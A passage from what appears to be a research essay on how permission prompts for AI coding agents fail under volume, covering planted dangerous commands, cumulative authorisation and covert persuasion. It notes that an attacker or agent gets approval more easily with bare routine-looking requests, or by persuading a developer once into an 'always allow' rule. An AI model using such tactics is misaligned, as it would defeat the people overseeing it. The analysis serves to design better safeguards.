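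Nobody has yet run the equivalent test for permission prompts, a dose-response study that varies the number of requests and measures how well people judge them. Researchers could randomly assign developers to get 5, 20 or 60 prompts a day for a month of normal work. They could vary the number of prompts without changing the work by using Yan's method, which kept the agent's actions the same for everyone and changed only which of them triggered a prompt. They would plant dangerous commands, as Anthropic did, and place them at random. They would also sometimes ask developers what they had just approved, because someone who can't say probably didn't judge the request, even if it was harmless.

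Such a study would be expensive. Suppose 2% of prompts are planted dangerous commands. Over twenty working days, a developer with 60 prompts a day would see 24 of them, but one with 5 a day would see only 2. The researchers would need twelve times as many people in the group with fewer prompts to get the same number of tests. They could plant a higher percentage of dangerous commands in that group, but then its members would have more reason to expect danger.

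With several planted commands per person, the researchers could see whether individuals decline gradually or stop suddenly.

### The single grave request

The main objection to the volume thesis is that people save their attention for what matters. They may click through a thousand cookie banners and still think hard about a mortgage, an operation or a request to wipe a company's database. On this view, volume makes only trivial consents hollow, and anyone seeking consent to something serious still has to persuade people.

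Some evidence suggests that people scrutinize serious requests more than routine ones. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, although this may be because plans need more changes. Most people turned back at browser warnings about malware. Serious requests are also likely to involve open conversation, the setting where AI persuasion has worked best.

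People can give a request special attention only if they recognise that it is serious. A mortgage involves a meeting, a stack of paper and perhaps a solicitor, but an agent's request to delete a database may look like its request to list a folder. A developer's agent asks to run `python3 setup.py` in the same box it uses to ask to run the tests, though the script could do anything. Anthropic's testers missed most of the plainly dangerous commands, which appeared in a box they had seen many times before.

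This reply is partly about poor labelling. Someone who got one prompt a year could also misjudge `python3 setup.py`. Volume makes the problem worse because people learn what a harmless prompt looks like, and a dangerous one can then pass for harmless. Designers could weaken the reply by making serious requests look different. Salerno and colleagues, for example, suggest that prompts show whether the user could undo an action, so that people don't treat every action of the same type as equally risky. Somebody would still have to work out which actions are serious, and keep the special prompt rare enough that it doesn't become routine too.

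Trivial approvals can also add up to something serious. Hossain and colleagues call one version a "cumulative authorization failure", in which each step is permitted but together they do something the user has forbidden. Among participants with the two most informative prompts, 32% of these harmful requests got through, compared with 21% of harmful requests where the problem was visible in the request itself. The groups were small, so the gap is uncertain. Solove makes a similar point about aggregation.

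Small risks add up too. A developer who approves sixty commands a day approves 13,800 in a year of 230 working days. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the developer will see an average of about 1.4 harmful requests a year and, at the testers' catch rate, will approve more than one of them.

The objection holds for requests that are rare, clearly serious and separate from any routine. A patient considering surgery has not been approving operations all day, so persuasion is a more serious worry than rubber-stamping, although nobody has shown that AI persuasion works as well when the stakes are that high. The objection fails for most agent prompts, where serious and trivial requests appear in the same dialog box.

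### When tired people meet persuasive machines

Tired approvers don't need to be persuaded. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands that came with no special argument, so even an argument that convinced every tester could have raised that rate by only 14 percentage points.

An argument might even have lowered approval by making people look more closely at the request. Users of the privacy tool that Böhme and Köpsell studied were less likely to consent when the dialog asked politely. People in the study by Velez and colleagues noticed even restrained covert persuasion. They rated the persuading chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less inclined to keep using it. An attacker who controlled a coding agent would often be more likely to get approval by sending a bare, ordinary-looking request than by arguing for it.

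Persuasion could be more useful earlier, for getting a standing permission, because the agent, or an attacker who controls it, would need to persuade the developer only once. The effect on opinions in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues had mostly worn off within ten months, but an "always allow" rule has no expiry date, so it could remain in place after the developer stopped believing the argument for it.

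Small agreements may also prepare people for larger ones. In the donation experiment, people rated the AI system well above the canvassers on "commitment escalation", usually understood as moving from small commitments to bigger ones. They also rated it higher on everything else, so they may have been impressed with it overall. No one seems to have tested whether a day of approving an agent's commands makes people easier to persuade.

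People may be passive towards AI for reasons other than tiredness. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it. If people generally think arguing with software is pointless, they could be less likely to resist both its arguments and its requests. Developers who correct their agents all day may be an exception, because the agents change course in response.

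Asking people to confirm their decisions is an obvious defence against persuasion, but the extra prompts could make fatigue worse. Suppose an agent asks twice about every action, and a refusal at either prompt stops the action. The table gives a rough estimate of the result, based on the slope from the app store experiment and on the assumptions that each confirmation counts as another unchanging warning and that people judge the two prompts independently.

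| Actions already reviewed | Chance of stopping a harmful action with one prompt | With two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 99% |
| 20 | 82% | 93% |
| 40 | 73% | 73% |
| 60 | 61% | 42% |

The second prompt helps at first, makes no difference at about 40 actions, and does harm beyond that. Assuming independence makes the second prompt look better than it is, because someone who clicks through the first prompt will probably click through the second. The last row also relies on the slope holding for 120 warnings, which nobody has tested.

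Confirmation is a poor defence against persuasion, because someone who has just heard 37 claims in favour of an action will sincerely confirm that they want it. A delay might work better, since the effects of persuasion fade, but researchers have measured that fading over months, and a developer can't wait that long to run a command.

Other defences don't add to the user's work. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could look for it by asking the chatbot the same questions over time and comparing the answers. For agents, another option is an automated reviewer like Anthropic's, which never sees the agent's explanations.
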